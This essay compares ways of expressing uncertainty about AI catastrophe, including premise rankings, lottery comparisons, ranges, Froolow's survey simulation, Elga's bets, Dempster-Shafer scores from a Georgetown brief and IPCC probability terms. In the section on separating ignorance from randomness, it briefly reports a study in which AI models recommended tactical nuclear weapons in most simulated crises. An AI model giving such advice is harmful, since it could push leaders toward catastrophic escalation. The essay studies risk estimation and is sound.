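A conclusion that needs several premises can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Carlsmith's conclusion, for example, can't be more likely than disempowerment is given the four premises before it. Someone who finds any one premise extremely unlikely can therefore judge the conclusion extremely unlikely without estimating the others.

The ranking also shows which premise would raise the total most if one became certain of it, which is always the lowest. For Carlsmith, that is alignment difficulty or disempowerment, but his ranking alone would not show how much the total would rise.

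The lowest-ranked premise is a natural place to start looking for mistakes, but not always the best one. A premise slightly higher up may deserve attention first if a cheap experiment could test it and nobody knows how to test the lowest one. A ranking by confidence doesn't show how much evidence supports each premise or how easy it would be to get more.

Comparing each premise with its own negation shows whether its probability is above or below 50%. Carlsmith found four of his premises more likely than not and two, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, less likely than not. Because the total is the product of all six probabilities, the two below 50% keep it under 25%, whatever the other four are. The comparisons therefore rule out the more worried person's 70%, but they allow a total arbitrarily close to zero. If Carlsmith had found all six premises more likely than not, the total would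 have to be above (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

Comparisons can also include a multiple, as in "at least twice as likely". These convey more than a ranking without requiring an exact credence. For example, someone might think that each of three premises, given the earlier ones, is at least nine times as likely as its negation. Each premise then has a probability of at least 90% given the earlier ones, and all three together have a probability of at least 0.9³, or about 73%. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) gives a general method for finding the logical rules that such comparisons obey.

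### Premises that presuppose other premises

On one reading, "Disempowerment is less likely than strong incentives" compares two stages of Carlsmith's story, each including everything that has to happen first. The later stage is then never more likely than the earlier one, because it requires everything the earlier one does and more. Ranking the stages this way would mostly reproduce the order Carlsmith listed them in.

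The useful comparison is conditional. Is disempowerment, supposing that the first four premises are true, less likely than strong incentives, supposing only that APS systems are feasible? Koopman studied comparisons of this kind, which people write as

(X given Y) ≿ (Z given W)

Conditional comparisons can determine an exact probability even when nobody states a number. Suppose someone thinks that two premises are as likely as not to be true together, and that the second, given the first, is exactly as likely as the first. If the first has probability p, then p × p = 0.5, so p must be 1/√2, or about 71%. Ibeling and colleagues use this example to show that conditional comparisons can require a probability that can't be written as a fraction, whereas any consistent set of plain comparisons can be satisfied using only fractions.

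Conditional comparisons don't always determine the exact probabilities, though. Ibeling and colleagues consider three outcomes with probabilities of 15%, 20% and 65%. Changing these to 12%, 19% and 69% alters none of the comparisons between them, conditional or not. If the outcomes were a catastrophe, a narrow escape and no serious danger, two people could agree on every comparison and still differ by three percentage points on the chance of catastrophe.

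Avoiding numbers doesn't make the logic easier either. Ibeling and colleagues measured how hard it is, in the worst case, for a computer to check whether any probabilities fit a set of statements. For plain comparisons, the problem belongs to a well-known class of hard problems, and allowing sums of probabilities keeps it in that class. For conditional comparisons, it is as hard as checking statements with any mixture of sums and products, which mathematicians suspect is harder still. A computer can easily check a handful of premises, but replacing Carlsmith's six numbers with conditional comparisons does not make the logic simpler.

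### Measuring a premise with lottery tickets

A ranking becomes much more precise if it includes events whose chances everybody knows. Take a fair lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win, and compare blocks of tickets with Carlsmith's alignment premise, supposing that the two before it are true. Someone with his credences would answer as follows:

- Is the premise at least as likely as a win for one of tickets 1–50? No.
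- For one of tickets 1–25? Yes.
- 1–37? Yes.
- 1–43? No.
- 1–40? Yes.
- 1–41? No.

The credence must therefore be at least 40% and less than 41%. Each question roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so seven questions are always enough to find a range this narrow. Smaller lotteries need fewer questions but give a wider range. The table shows what the range for Carlsmith's total would have been if he had compared each of his six premises with lotteries of different sizes.

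| Tickets in the lottery | Most questions needed per premise | Range for the total |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery, only the ranking | – | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% to 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9% to 14% |
| 10 | 4 | 4.1% to 11% |
| 100 | 7 | 5.1% to 5.7% |

Four questions about each premise would have been enough to show that his total was neither 0.006% nor 70%.

The statistician Leonard Savage used the same idea in the 1950s to get from comparisons to exact numbers, and Neth builds on his proof. For a lottery with n tickets, let k be the number of tickets in the largest block that is no more likely to contain the winning ticket than the claim is to be true. As n grows, k/n approaches a single number, which is the credence. Neth compares this with measuring the area of a shape by counting the squares it covers on finer and finer graph paper. The proof requires a person to compare claims with lotteries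 of any size. Savage thought this was realistic because one can always imagine tossing a coin a few more times.

Neth also explains how to find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely. The person is offered the same prize on either event and chooses which one to bet on. Ramsey's method of measuring belief requires knowing how much more a person values one outcome than another, and assumes that they always choose the option with the best average result. Neth's method requires only a prize the person wants and consistent choices between simple bets, so it can measure the credences of people who make mistakes in more complicated gambles. It still doesn't work for events that would leave nobody alive to collect the prize, but it could be used for premises about timelines or incentives.

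Comparing a premise with the chance of winning a 100-ticket lottery will probably not satisfy someone who objects to numbers. A person who says the premise is at least as likely as a win with 40 tickets, but not 41, has in effect given a credence of 40%, which is just as open to the complaint of false precision. Most people couldn't make such a fine comparison. They might be sure that the alignment premise is more likely than a win with 10 tickets and less likely than a win with 80, but have no opinion about anything in between.

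Having no opinion about which of two things is more likely is different from thinking they are equally likely. If the premise were exactly as likely as the winning lottery ticket being among a given 50, it would be less likely than the winning ticket being among those 50 plus one more. But someone who has no opinion about how the premise compares with 50 tickets usually has none about 51 either. An exact tie is the most precise comparison possible, and the ties in Carlsmith's ranking may exist only because he rounded his credences to the nearest 5%.

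Incomplete rankings break de Finetti's first rule, but they are common. Neth mentions someone who has some idea how likely life on Mars is and how likely rain is tomorrow, but no opinion about which is likelier. Neth excludes such people because he wants exact credences. An incomplete ranking instead fits a set of probabilities, in this case everything between 10% and 80%, which makes it a form of imprecise credence.

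### Rankings that no probabilities fit

A complete ranking can obey de Finetti's four rules and still fit no set of probabilities. De Finetti himself asked whether this could happen. Conder and Slinko (2004) recount that Savage showed it cannot if one can divide the possibilities into any number of equally likely parts. But in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that it can when the number of possible outcomes is finite and at least five.

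Suppose that exactly one of five companies, numbered 1 to 5, will be the first to build superhuman AI. Someone makes four comparisons, which would mean the following if the companies had probabilities p₁ to p₅:

- Company 4 is less likely to be first than "1 or 3": p₄ < p₁ + p₃
- "2 or 3" is less likely than "1 or 4": p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄
- "1 or 5" is less likely than "3 or 4": p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄
- "1, 3 or 4" is less likely than "2 or 5": p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅

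The left-hand sides add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, and so do the right-hand sides. If all four comparisons were true, this sum would be smaller than itself, so no probabilities can satisfy all four.

De Finetti's rules still allow all four comparisons. To see why, suppose companies 1 to 5 hold 10, 18, 16, 25 and 30 lottery tickets, 99 in all, and rank every combination of companies by its number of tickets. This ranking satisfies the rules because it comes from probabilities. It agrees with the first three comparisons by a single ticket each (25 against 26, 34 against 35, and 40 against 41). It disagrees with the fourth, because "1, 3 or 4" has 51 tickets and "2 or 5" has 48.

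No combination has 49 or 50 tickets, so these two are adjacent in the ranking. If we swap them, the ranking is still complete and still contains no circles. Additivity also holds, because the two combinations share no company and together include every company, so no company can be added to both or removed from both.

A person who acted on these comparisons would lose money. Suppose they hold four bets, one on each left-hand side, each paying $1 if it wins. They think each right-hand side is more likely, so they should be willing to pay a cent to exchange each bet for one on the corresponding right-hand side. After four exchanges, they have paid four cents for bets that pay exactly what the old ones would have: $2 if company 1, 3 or 4 is first, and $1 if company 2 or 5 is.

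The logician Dana Scott published a condition in 1964 that rules out all such cases. Take two lists of events, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, chosen so that whatever happens, equally many events on each list come true. If each A except the last is at least as likely as the B in the same position, then the last B must be at least as likely as the last A:

if A₁ ≿ B₁, …, Aₙ₋₁ ≿ Bₙ₋₁, then Bₙ ≿ Aₙ

The probabilities on the two lists have the same total, so if each A is more probable than its matching B in every pair but the last, the last A can't also be more probable than its B. A ranking of finitely many events fits some set of probabilities exactly when it obeys this condition and de Finetti's first three rules.

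Scott's condition is an endless series of rules, one for each length of list. Ibeling and colleagues proved that no finite number of ordinary rules about comparisons could replace it. But a short list of simple rules is enough if people may also add probabilities, as in "X and Y have a greater combined probability than Z". Ibeling and colleagues therefore suggest that doing without addition may be an artificial restriction.

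Someone who only ranks Carlsmith's six premises can't run into this problem, because every ranking fits some set of credences. It can arise when people compare combinations, such as "either a treaty or a lucky breakthrough in alignment" against "either a technical limit or a war that stops AI development". Each comparison may look reasonable even if no set of credences fits all of them, and checking them one at a time won't reveal the conflict.

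### Are comparisons more basic than numbers?

Some philosophers not only use comparisons to measure credences but also hold that a person's degrees of belief consist entirely of such comparisons. *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism* (Elliott, 2020) examines this view, called comparativism, without endorsing it. On this view, Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise is shorthand for where he ranks it among coins, lotteries and everything else he has opinions about. Asking "Why not 41%?" would then make sense only if his confidence distinguished between 40 lottery tickets and 41.

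A ranking doesn't seem to capture statements like "I'm twice as confident in this as in that". If you square all of a person's credences, the order stays the same, but 40% and 20% become 16% and 4%, so a claim that was twice as likely as another is now four times as likely. If a person's confidence consists only of a ranking, it's hard to see how "twice" could be right and "four times" wrong.

Comparativists answer with an analogy to mass. Elliott explains that one object is twice as massive as another if it balances two copies of the other joined together. This definition uses only the comparison "as massive as" and the act of joining. Similarly, one claim is twice as likely as a second claim if it is as likely as "A or B", where A and B are incompatible and each is as likely as the second claim. Suppose one claim is as likely as a win for one of tickets 1–20, and another is as likely as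 a win for one of tickets 1–40. Tickets 21–40 are as likely to include the winner as tickets 1–20 are, so the claim matched to tickets 1–40 is twice as likely as the other. The squared numbers don't show this ratio because they don't add up properly. Tickets 1–20 and tickets 21–40 get 4% each, but tickets 1–40 get 16%.

The answer works only if the person has opinions about enough other things. Ibeling and colleagues compare a credence of 2/3 in a claim with a credence of 3/5. People with either credence would rank a certainty, the claim, its negation and an impossibility in the same order. But someone at 2/3 is twice as confident in the claim as in its negation, and someone at 3/5 is one and a half times as confident. If two such people had no other opinions, a comparativist would have to say their beliefs are the same. Neth suggests that comparisons are psychologically real and numbers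 are only a device for describing them. This makes it easier to accept that some people's beliefs have no unique numbers. Nearly everybody has opinions about coins and lotteries, so such cases should be rare.

Elliott is more concerned about people whose comparisons are inconsistent. The usual version of the mass analogy requires a ranking to obey Scott's condition and the other rules, which ordinary people's rankings don't. Yet an ordinary, slightly muddled person can seemingly still be twice as confident of one thing as of another. Starting from a suggestion by Ramsey, Elliott develops weaker rules under which such ratios still make sense, and shows that any weaker rules would break the analogy with mass. He leaves open whether real people obey even his weaker rules.

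For arguments about AI, whether rankings or credences are more basic matters less than how many comparisons a speaker is prepared to make. Ranking six premises involves only 15 comparisons, one for each pair. Giving each premise a credence also commits the speaker to comparing it with every possible block of lottery tickets. Someone willing to make only those 15 comparisons has a good reason to publish a ranking without numbers, though nobody could calculate an overall probability from it.

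### Decisions that a ranking can support

Some choices only require knowing which of two outcomes is more likely. In an example by Neth, an urn contains red, yellow and black marbles in unknown numbers. Ann would rather win a dollar if the next marble is red than if it is black, so she thinks red is more likely. She must choose between two bets. Both pay $2 for yellow, but one pays $1 for red and the other pays $1 for black. She should take the bet that pays for red, and she doesn't need numerical probabilities to see this.

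The same reasoning would help a grant-maker who can fund only one of two emergency plans, each for a different kind of AI accident. If the plans cost the same and would prevent the same amount of harm, the grant-maker should fund the one for the likelier accident. If the costs or harms differ, it also matters how much likelier one accident is than the other, and the ranking does not include that information.

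The best-known comparison in the debate about AI risk is of this harder kind. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The statement lists all three dangers as priorities but doesn't compare their probabilities. Someone could sign it while thinking a terrible pandemic is a hundred times more likely than extinction from AI, because priority also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much anyone can do about it.

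Suppose there is a 20% chance this century of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, which means 20 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Suppose also that a given sum of money would reduce either risk by the same proportion.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths from AI | Which is likelier? | Where the money saves more lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | The pandemic | AI |
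| 0.25% | 20 million | The pandemic | Equal |
| 0.1% | 8 million | The pandemic | Pandemics |

The ranking by probability is the same in every row, so it can't show the funder where to spend the money. To decide that, the funder only has to judge whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than drawing one particular ticket from a lottery of 400. Someone who can't choose between 1% and 10% could answer immediately, because both are well above 1 in 400, or 0.25%.

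Many decisions have a threshold like this. In the earlier example of a restriction worth having if the risk is above 5%, the person judging the risk has to decide whether catastrophe is more likely than drawing one particular ticket out of 20. Setting the threshold requires numbers for the costs and benefits, and sometimes a moral judgement. For example, someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent would set the funder's threshold far below one in 400. But the person judging the risk only has to say which side of the threshold it is on. The comparison doesn't help if they can't tell, for example because they think the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% and the threshold is 0.25%.

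## Ranges, and separate scores for Belief and Plausibility

A person who can't decide whether a premise deserves 40% or 41% may be willing to say "30% to 50%". Suppose Carlsmith had given a range for each of his six premises, extending equally far above and below his credence but capped at 100%. Multiplying the six lowest values gives the bottom of the range for the overall probability, and multiplying the six highest gives the top.

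| Range around each credence | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 points either way | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 points either way | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| 20 points either way | 0.4% | 26% |

If the credence in each premise could be ten points higher or lower, the highest overall probability is about eight times the lowest. The two premises at 40% contribute most to this gap, because ten points is a larger share of a lower credence.

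The total reaches either extreme only if all six credences are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, and every value in each range were equally likely, the total would fall between roughly 3% and 7% nine times out of ten. But the errors may well be linked, as the premises may be.

A range of 1.6% to 12.7% is precise enough for the funder whose threshold was 0.25%, but not for deciding on the restriction, which was worth having only above 5%.

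### An average that made the risk look small

A range doesn't show whether some of its values are more probable than others. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Froolow, a health economist writing under a pseudonym, tried to estimate how probable each level of risk was. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed AGI would be invented and left out catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Froolow's model picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

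Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is that low, and gave 1.6% as the headline figure. Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the risk at about 15% and had said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would drastically change its plans.

The results cluster at the low end because a low answer reduces a product more than a high one can raise it. Four premises at 60% multiply to 13%. Adding a fifth at 10% reduces the product to 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% leaves it unchanged.

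Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper about why we see no aliens. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the paper's point by imagining that God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average number of civilisations is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails.

This works for aliens because the question is how likely it is that there are none, which can't be worked out from the average number of civilisations. For AI, the question is how likely a catastrophe is, and the answer is an average over the probabilities you consider possible. Suppose two independent premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, and you think these are equally likely. The chance that both premises are true is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Three of these four cases are below 10%,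 so you probably live in a low-risk world. But your credence that both premises are true should be the mean of the four, which is 25%. Multiplying the average probabilities of the two premises, 50% each, gives the same result.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* states the general rule:

mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much x and y rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are independent. So greater uncertainty about independent factors doesn't change the mean of their product if each factor's mean stays the same. The article tests this on Carlsmith's premises. As the uncertainty about each premise grew, the median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while its mean barely changed.

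Froolow's own results show why 1.6% is too low as a credence. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more, and those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability.

The low figure of 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of odds, which is very sensitive to extreme answers. When Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the figure rose to about 7%. Froolow also contrasted the 1.6% with 18.7%, the result of averaging the answers to each question first, again with the geometric mean of odds, and then multiplying. Changing the order of the two steps therefore changes the result almost twelvefold. With the ordinary mean, the order makes almost no difference. Multiplying the average answers gives 9.74%, and averaging the 5,000 simulated risks gives 9.65%.

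The effect also reverses if, as Soares thinks, survival requires several things to go right. Suppose it requires two conditions, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The median chance of survival is then 9%, which makes catastrophe look 91% likely, although the mean chance of catastrophe is 75%. Being unsure can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so a method that gives either result depending on how someone words the premises isn't measuring the danger.

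The claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3% doesn't depend on which average Froolow uses, but it does depend on whose answers go into the model. When Froolow used only the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the share of simulated worlds below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. Froolow also acknowledged that the method fails if the premises are correlated, and that treating a survey of people interested in AI risk as a reliable distribution was probably the weakest part of the argument. The simulation turns disagreement between people into different possible worlds. If half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%, one group may be wrong, and the split doesn't show that the world has an even chance of being safe.

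Froolow's more practical point is that an average can hide a reason to investigate. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should take the precaution. But if the 10% comes from an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, and research could find out which, it may be better to do that first. Froolow wanted funders to find out whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, because the answers to that question best distinguished the safe worlds from the dangerous ones.

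### Ranges without weights

Froolow's model weights each level of risk by the share of simulations in which it occurred. Anyone with such a distribution also has a single credence, which is its mean. The spread also indicates how far that credence might move as evidence comes in.

An imprecise credence is a range that gives no weights to the values inside it. Someone whose credence in premise B is 10% to 80% doesn't claim that 45% is more likely to be right than 20%, or that the two are equally likely. Without weights there is no mean to calculate, and averaging the two ends to get 45% would add information that the person doesn't claim to have.

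When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee applies Bayes's rule. If the evidence is nine times as likely when B is true as when it is false, a range of 10% to 80% becomes 50% to 97%. But a range of 0% to 100% stays the same, because each credence in it moves to another place in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A person who says that the risk from AI "could be anything", and means it literally, could never learn anything about it. The philosopher Susanna Rinard answers that nobody should ever be in such a state of total ignorance.

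Evidence can also make a range wider. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether some claim is true. Someone who does know writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and then paints over the heads and tails markings. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Before the toss, your credence in heads was 50%. Now it has to match your credence in the claim, which is the whole range from 0% to 100%.

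### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that vague evidence calls for an imprecise credence. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has a single number, even when a range looks reasonable. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. This evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so a range such as 10% to 80% looks reasonable.

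In his argument, someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. You know in advance that both are coming, and you care only about money.

| | If the next object is toothpaste | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Refusing both bets means turning down a certain $5. Nobody with a single credence would do that, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%. But with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and the expected value of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If it is reasonable to refuse a bet that some committee members dislike, you could reasonably refuse both.

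Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. You could bet as if your credence were 45%, the middle of the range, but then you might as well have that credence instead of a range. You could narrow your range to 60% to 80% after refusing Bet A, so that you would accept Bet B, but that would mean changing your mind about the bag without learning anything about it. You could also plan to accept Bet B if you refuse Bet A. But Bet B offers exactly what it would have offered if there had never been a Bet A, so Elga sees no reason to treat it differently.

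Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the argument fails against a rule found by the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If you have accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees you $5, so you would accept it. If you have refused Bet A, you would refuse Bet B too, because its expected loss could be as high as $7.50, and you would end up with nothing. You can foresee this when someone offers you Bet A, so you accept both bets. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga differently, arguing that his assumptions about rationality are too strong.

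Sahlin and Weirich's rule gives the most pessimistic committee member a great deal of influence over decisions about AI. If the risk is 1.6% to 12.7%, the restriction that sacrifices 1% of everything at stake and removes a fifth of the risk lowers the worst expected loss from 12.7% to about 11%. The rule therefore favours the restriction, and would still favour it if the bottom of the range were 0.1%. This means that a person who follows the rule must justify the top of the range as carefully as others must justify a single number.

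### Separating ignorance from randomness

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different replacement for a single probability. Lohn argues that probability suits randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, but not ignorance, such as not knowing what is drawn on the faces. For example, one study found that AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That percentage describes randomness in the models' behaviour, but not our ignorance of how a real crisis would differ from the simulation or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice. Lohn thinks ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes.

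Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn gives three answers for how sure you should be that a star will come up.

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: the support for a star | 1/6 | You know of one star |
| Plausibility: what remains after subtracting the support against a star | 4/6 | You know of two blank faces |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three faces you have seen has a star |

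Belief and Plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory. Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For a star on the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A Belief of 0.8 in a claim, unlike a probability of 0.8, doesn't imply a Belief of 0.2 in its opposite. Lohn's example is a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony supports Mustard's guilt to degree 0.8, but the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that Mustard is innocent. The triplet for Mustard's guilt is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

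Lohn applies this to two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the skeptics, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the concerned group, who put it at 25%. He converts each triplet to a probability with the formula C/(C + N), where C is Belief in catastrophe and N is Belief in no catastrophe. The formula leaves out ignorance, so the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe despite their different probabilities.

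| Group | Triplet [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |

With these numbers, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different levels of Belief. The example also requires the concerned group to have arrived at its 25% estimate despite being 99.8% ignorant. But it shows that we can't tell from a gap between two probabilities which part of the evidence people disagree about.

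### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%. Before combining their opinions, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If the experts are certain that there will be no catastrophe to those degrees, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other gives three kinds of result:

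- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the triplet becomes [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

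The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. Dempster's rule makes sense if both are well informed and have separate evidence. Yager's is more suitable if their disagreement is a sign that they don't know enough.

Dempster's rule combines the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. In this case the rule gives the same answer as multiplying their odds, 15 to 85 and 20 to 80, which come to about 1 to 23. That would be right if both experts had started at 50% and then found independent evidence against catastrophe. If they read the same articles, the rule counts the same evidence twice. For that situation Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is close to an average. It gives about 17% for these two experts, the same as the geometric mean of their odds. Most AI experts have read many of the same arguments, so pooling is usually the safer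 choice.

Lohn also works through two other readings of the 15% and 20%. In one, everything the experts don't assign to catastrophe counts as ignorance. In the other, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the remaining 70% to ignorance.

| Reading of the experts' numbers | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
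| The same | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the analyst's choices. If the analyst asked the experts for full triplets, he or she would have less to guess but would still have to choose a rule. Lohn accepts that the "strange and varied outcomes" from different rules are an important shortcoming.

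Dempster's rule can give very strange results. In an example modelled on one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% certain that the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack and 1% certain that it will be a power cut. Another is 99% certain that it will be a stock market crash and 1% certain that it will be a power cut. The power cut is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the others and gives the power cut a Belief of 1. Yager's rule gives the power cut a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

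### Testing the proposal

The objection that nobody could justify a probability of 0.25 also applies to a Belief of 0.0005. Lohn concedes that both are attempts to "quantify the unknowable" and that policymakers should be equally sceptical of both. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn's case doesn't depend on accuracy, because his main aim is to communicate risk better.

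Converting a triplet into a probability brings back the problem that Lohn wants to avoid. For the die, C/(C + N) gives 1/3, which assumes that the unseen faces have stars as often as the ones you have seen. Splitting the ignorance equally between star and no star gives 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12. A 40-cent ticket that pays $1 for a star is worth buying at 5/12 but not at 1/3. Belief and Plausibility put the ticket's value between 17 and 67 cents, a range that doesn't determine whether to buy it.

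The formula does much worse when all the evidence is on one side. An expert with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against might have the triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99]. The formula turns this into a probability of 0.01/0.01, or 100%, while splitting the ignorance equally gives 50.5%. For an expert with no evidence at all, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a longstanding critic of Dempster-Shafer theory, argued that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. In the die example, 1/6 is the probability of rolling the one face you know has a star, and 4/6 is the probability of rolling a face that you don't know to be blank. Neither is the probability of rolling a star. In a 1990 paper that Lohn cites, Pearl concluded that people who represent and update partial knowledge in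 this way end up with beliefs that can't support rational decisions. Lohn also quotes Pearl's concession that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

Plausibility needs care because it is high for claims people know little about. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high Plausibility might lead governments to act more aggressively on AI. But a claim nobody has investigated has a triplet of [0, 0, 1] and a Plausibility of 1, so a high score could equally be a reason to do research.

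Long arguments also tend to produce low Belief and fairly high Plausibility. Suppose each of six premises has a Belief of 0.4 and a Plausibility of 0.9, and the evidence for each is independent. The conclusion then has a Belief of 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, and a Plausibility of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A policymaker can see from these two scores that the evidence hardly supports the conclusion but doesn't come close to ruling it out, which they couldn't see from a single probability.

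In practice, Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer both questions in words, and their answers would distinguish someone who has studied the danger and found it small from someone who has hardly studied it. Turning the answers into a triplet is harder. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they have. For the die the answer is a half, because everyone knows that it has six faces, but nobody knows how much information an assessment of AI risk needs.

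## The climate panel's calibrated words

Climate scientists have long answered questions like Lohn's in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, gives its authors two fixed lists of terms, one for how likely something is and one for how well the evidence supports a finding. Psychologists have tested how ordinary readers understand the first list, and their results are evidence of what would happen if a panel on AI copied it.

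### A "serious possibility"

The idea of fixing what such words mean comes from intelligence work. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* quotes an account of a March 1951 CIA estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked members of the board for their figures, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

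Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued that analysts should use a few expressions of probability consistently. In his opening example, an officer describing an aerial photograph says that there is an airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that it is "possible" that the other side will extend it. The first statement reports what the photograph shows and the second gives fairly clear odds, but the third rules out almost nothing.

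In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a CIA survey that found general agreement on what "probable" means but much disagreement about most other terms. Even so, the editors who republished Kent's essay noted that his efforts to put numbers on such judgements "did not prevail".

### The two scales

The IPCC went further than the CIA and tied each likelihood term to a range of probabilities in its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

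| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors can get the probability from statistics, models or expert judgement. When they know enough to give a more exact range, they should give that instead of a word. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea, so the term suits a coin that many tosses have shown to be fair but not a coin that nobody has tossed.

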